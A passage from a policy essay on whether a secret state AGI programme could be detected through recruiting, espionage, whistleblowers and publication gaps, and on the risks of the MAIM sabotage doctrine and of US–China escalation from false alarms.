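A hidden project would have trouble recruiting from such a small group. California law bars most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so AI researchers often move between companies and take what they know with them. The policy researcher Dean Ball told AI Frontiers that if a government asked top engineers to live in rural North Dakota, they would go to a start-up. Nearly half of top AI researchers come from China by some measures, so American background checks could rule out many of the best candidates. China's government has more power to keep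 its researchers in place, as the reports about DeepSeek employees' passports suggest.

However, a secret project need not isolate all its staff. Sella Nevo, who led a study of AI security at the research organisation RAND, says that most laboratory staff do not need direct access to a model's weights, so the strictest rules would affect only small groups. A project run this way could keep most of its staff in ordinary offices, with a believable account of their work.

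Stealing ideas would only partly make up for a shortage of people. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spies can copy designs and engineering documents but can't easily copy a good researcher's sense of which problems are worth pursuing. It also argues that stolen ideas about algorithms would matter less if progress comes mainly from making models bigger.

#### Spies and whistleblowers

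Foreign spies would probably learn about a large project before the public did. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) calls security at most AI laboratories "remarkably lax". In 2024, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying hundreds of confidential files on the company's AI hardware while secretly working with Chinese firms. A military laboratory would be better protected than Google, but Los Alamos had several spies despite its very tight security.

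Whistleblowers are more likely to inform the public, and the law protects some of them. California's SB 53 forbids large AI developers from punishing staff who handle serious safety risks and report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to work as checks on an AI treaty, because insiders can confirm many kinds of claim.

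People in classified programmes have much less freedom to speak out than employees of AI companies. An American with a security clearance can complain to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees in Congress, where the complaint may stay secret, but risks prison by going to a journalist. In China the risk would be greater. More than two dozen people described the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI to one reporter, so a lack of whistleblowers is fairly good evidence that companies like these have no secret AGI project, but only weak evidence that a military has none.

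#### Silence in the journals

Flerov's method of inferring secret work from missing publications works badly for AI, because companies now routinely withhold research details. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing competition and safety. Other leading companies have also become more guarded. Someone looking for gaps in the literature today would find them on nearly every important topic, and competition or safety concerns could explain them. Moonshot and other Chinese developers publish a good deal about their methods, but a secret programme could exist alongside this published work.

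Missing people would be a better sign of a secret project than missing papers. If twenty well-known researchers left their jobs within a few months, stopped publishing and named no new employer, their colleagues would notice. No such disappearance is publicly known. This is moderate evidence against a secret project that recruited leading researchers, but not against one that hired little-known ones. DeepSeek, for example, built its models largely with young graduates of Chinese universities.

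### Acting on a false alarm

Mistaken suspicion becomes much more dangerous if governments are prepared to act on it. In a 2025 policy paper, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project with cyberattacks or even missiles.

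In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objects that MAIM requires each side to see how far the other has got. Chips and data centres are easiest to watch, but they may be poor measures of progress. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials, partly because the company achieved so much with modest resources. Work spread over many laboratories is harder to follow, and a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it. A state could also spread false information to seem further behind than it is.

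Arnold describes two errors American analysts could make. They might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence and set off an attack. Or they might miss a new model design and let China win. If leaders believe that missing a real programme would end their country's independence, they will be tempted to strike on thin evidence.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They would reduce the danger with inspections, regular talks and small acts of sabotage as warnings before anything worse. They also expect the final stage of development to take months or years, which would leave time to check. They are right that states would spy on and sabotage each other anyway. But their answer depends on inspections that don't exist yet, and a doctrine that presents sabotage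 as self-defence could make leaders quicker to use it.

A simple calculation shows how much certainty an attack would require. Let *p* be the probability that a dangerous programme is real, *s* the chance that an attack would stop it, *H* the harm this would prevent, and *C* the harm the attack itself would cause. The attack does more good than harm only if:

*p* × *s* × *H* > *C*

Suppose the resulting war would be a quarter as bad as the rival's success, and the attack would have a 50% chance of working. Then *p* has to be more than 50%. In the first section's example with false alarms, a convincing report of a secret programme was right only 47% of the time.

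In August 2026, CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, by the former White House official Jacob Stokes, recommended that American officials run a scenario exercise to work out when and how they might try to keep China from building AGI. The options included strikes on Chinese data centres, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. Yet Stokes's report acknowledges that the arrival of AGI might not be observable.

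At an online event in September, Stokes said that American agencies should work out what intelligence they would need before taking extreme measures. He admitted that such measures could draw the two countries into full-scale war, according to the Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026). William Hartung, a military analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called attacking data centres extremely reckless.

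Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese newspaper Global Times, responded in *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标* (2026) that China should treat a US strike on its data centres as a declaration of war and hit targets on US soil. Neither Hu nor Stokes speaks for a government, but Hu's reply suggests how quickly a strike based on a mistake could escalate.

The leaders of the United States and China discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told officials to arrange further talks. After another summit in September, the United States announced a regular AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. If American analysts became suspicious of a site such as Beijing Military City, officials could use the channel to ask about it before anyone considered an attack.

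China could lie in its answer, and the United States might not believe even a truthful answer. In 2002 Iraq truthfully denied having banned weapons, and the American government invaded anyway. A denial would be more convincing if it could be checked, for example through a site visit or electricity records.
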